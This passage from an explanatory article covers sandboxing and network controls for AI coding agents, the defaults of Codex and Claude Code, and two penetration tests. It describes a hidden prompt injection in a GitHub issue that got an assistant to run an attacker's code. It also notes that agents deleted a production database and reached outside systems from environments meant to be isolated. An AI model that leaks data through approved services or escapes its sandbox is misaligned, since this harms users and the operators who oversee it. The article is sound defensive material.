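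The address list would also block Hall and Engelbrecht's attack, which got past all the package controls. The setup script couldn't fetch its commands unless the attacker had put them on an approved site.

### What the rules still permit

Data can leave the sandbox through an approved service. The malicious package can't read the tracker token, but it can still use it, because the proxy adds the real token to any request that a program in the sandbox sends to the tracker with the placeholder. The package could then post data in a ticket comment, which the attacker could read if customers can read the shop's tickets. The agent could post the same comment after reading a hostile ticket, even without a malicious package. The token's scope limits what the package or the agent can do.

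An agent can also do harm through an approved API. A sandbox that allowed connections to PocketOS's hosting company would not have stopped the agent from deleting the database.

The third gap is the finished currency-conversion change, which will run on the shop's servers, outside the agent's sandbox. If the package added a line that copies customers' addresses to an outsider, the line would do nothing in the sandbox and start working after release. *Agentic AI and Security* therefore recommends reviewing an agent's output carefully even when the agent worked in a container. A reviewer may still miss the line, so the servers also need their own network limits.

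A sandbox doesn't keep information from the model provider either. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* notes that the files Claude reads go to the provider with or without one.

### Why an address list can't judge content

An allowed address can receive stolen data as well as legitimate data. The shop's repository and one that an attacker opened that morning share GitHub's address. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data out. The example profile in OpenAI's *Permissions* allows all of GitHub's subdomains, which is convenient for developers but carries the same risk.

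Most web traffic is encrypted, so a simple proxy checks only the hostname the program supplies. Some programs can supply an approved hostname and still reach a different site. An approved name can also lead to an address inside the company's network, as in the flaw in Google's database toolbox. The proxies in Claude Code and Codex refuse names that lead to the user's machine, and Codex also refuses names that lead to private networks. OpenAI says Codex's check reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

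A proxy that decrypts traffic can inspect the content but can still miss leaks. It could search outgoing requests for known passwords, but a malicious program can encode a password so that it no longer matches. Leaked source code is even harder to detect, because developers often have good reasons to paste code into tickets. A proxy written for one service can apply narrower rules, such as letting the agent comment only on its current ticket. But someone has to write and maintain these rules for each service, and a permitted comment could still contain a secret.

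### How coding agents run by default

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives Codex's defaults as of May 2026. Those for Claude Code are from October 2026.

| | Codex on a developer's computer | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | On | Off until the user turns it on |
| Files that commands can change | The project and temporary folders, except `.git` and Codex's settings | The same folders, except many settings files and Git hooks |
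| Files that commands can read | Almost all | Almost all |
| Network | Off | Empty list, usually with a prompt for each new address |

By default, neither Codex nor Claude Code stops an agent from reading the keys in the home directory. This is less serious while the network is off, but Codex users who turn it on give the agent unrestricted network access unless they also turn on the proxy. Claude Code users can block reads outside the project with a few lines of settings.

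Claude Code's sandbox also covers only shell commands. As in Codex, local MCP servers run outside it with the user's full access. The shop's configuration therefore puts the boundary around the whole harness. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user changes a setting. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may retry it outside, usually with approval from the user or from auto mode. Users can turn off these retries, but some common tools, including Docker, don't work in the sandbox.

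Other editors have similar designs. Zed now sandboxes its agent's terminal and web-fetching tools by default. The agent can ask for temporary exceptions, but never for permission to write to `.git`. Haugland reports that a third of requests to Cursor on supported computers ran in its sandbox in February 2026.

Codex's cloud version first installs the project's dependencies with network access and any secrets the user has supplied. It then removes the secrets and normally turns off the network before the agent starts. This protects the secrets from a hijacked agent, but not from a malicious installation script, which would run while the secrets and the network are both available.

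Developers promote sandboxes partly because they reduce permission prompts, which users tend to approve without much thought. Haugland says sandboxed agents in Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. TrueFoundry, a vendor of AI infrastructure, reports that in Anthropic's internal testing, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. Both figures come from the companies that built the sandboxes, and neither measures how many attacks the sandboxes block.

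In Cursor's tests, the models also had to learn to work within the limits. Agents often kept repeating a blocked command, but they did much better once the harness reported which restriction had caused the failure.

### Two penetration tests

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, May 2026) describes two such tests that IBM Research carried out in 2025 on unnamed commercial agent products.

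The first product was an assistant that diagnoses and fixes issues in GitHub repositories. Its developers had restricted it to a list of approved commands, but some of them could start other programs. Someone without permission to change a repository could open an issue containing instructions invisible on the web page. If the owner then asked the assistant to handle the issue, those instructions could make it run the attacker's code. The developers had argued that by making this request, the owner consented to "any and all actions performed by the agent".

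A good sandbox would have contained the damage, but the testers connected from the assistant's container to their own server and could reach cloud storage that held copies of other customers' repositories.

The second product let users build chatbots with their own tools. It allowed users to run code by design, so the main protection was the container the code ran in. That container had no limits on outgoing connections and held leftover security certificates and the addresses of internal services. Files also stayed in storage between sessions, which could have let one user see another's data.

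The first product's developers had relied on their existing monitoring to detect unusual activity, but it raised no alarm because the requests came from a trusted internal service. Two products are too few to show how common these mistakes are, and the testers saw the first product's code, which sped up their work. But most of the failures were basic ones that the shop's configuration prevents.

Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent, in February 2026. It can run tools in containers, but its main session runs without a sandbox by default and with the user's privileges. In theory, a hijacked agent could therefore change OpenClaw's settings or code to turn off its protections.

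Agents under test in 2026 also reached outside systems from environments that were meant to be isolated.

### Limiting the damage afterwards

Good logs help an operator find out what an attacker reached. The operator should store them outside the sandbox, where a hijacked agent can't edit them. The proxy is a good place to record requests, but unless it decrypts the traffic, it can log only the address and not the content. A network log also doesn't show why the agent made a request. Eykholt and colleagues found that the products they tested didn't always record the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the results. With those records, the shop could trace a suspicious request back to the ticket that led to it.

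Rollback means returning to an earlier state. Anthropic's deployment guide describes an overlay, which saves the agent's changes in a separate layer and leaves the original files untouched. The developer can inspect the changes, then apply or discard them. Starting each task in a new sandbox with empty storage also removes anything a malicious package left behind, and would have prevented the leftover files in the second penetration test.

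Rollback works only on what the operator controls, so it can't recall an email, a payment or a stolen file. It also needs backups that the agent can't delete with its credentials, unlike those at PocketOS.

After an attack, the operator should stop the infected sandbox first, because malicious code that is still running could read any new keys. The operator should then replace every credential the code could have read, which might include cloud keys, publishing tokens and saved browser logins if the package ran in a developer's ordinary account. If the real tokens never left the proxy, there may be none to replace, but the operator still has to check the logs for requests the package made with them.

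Replacing a stolen key doesn't undo what the thief did with it. The intruders who stole Drift's tokens used them to look for more credentials, so the operator also needs to check for accounts, keys and software releases that nobody on the staff created.
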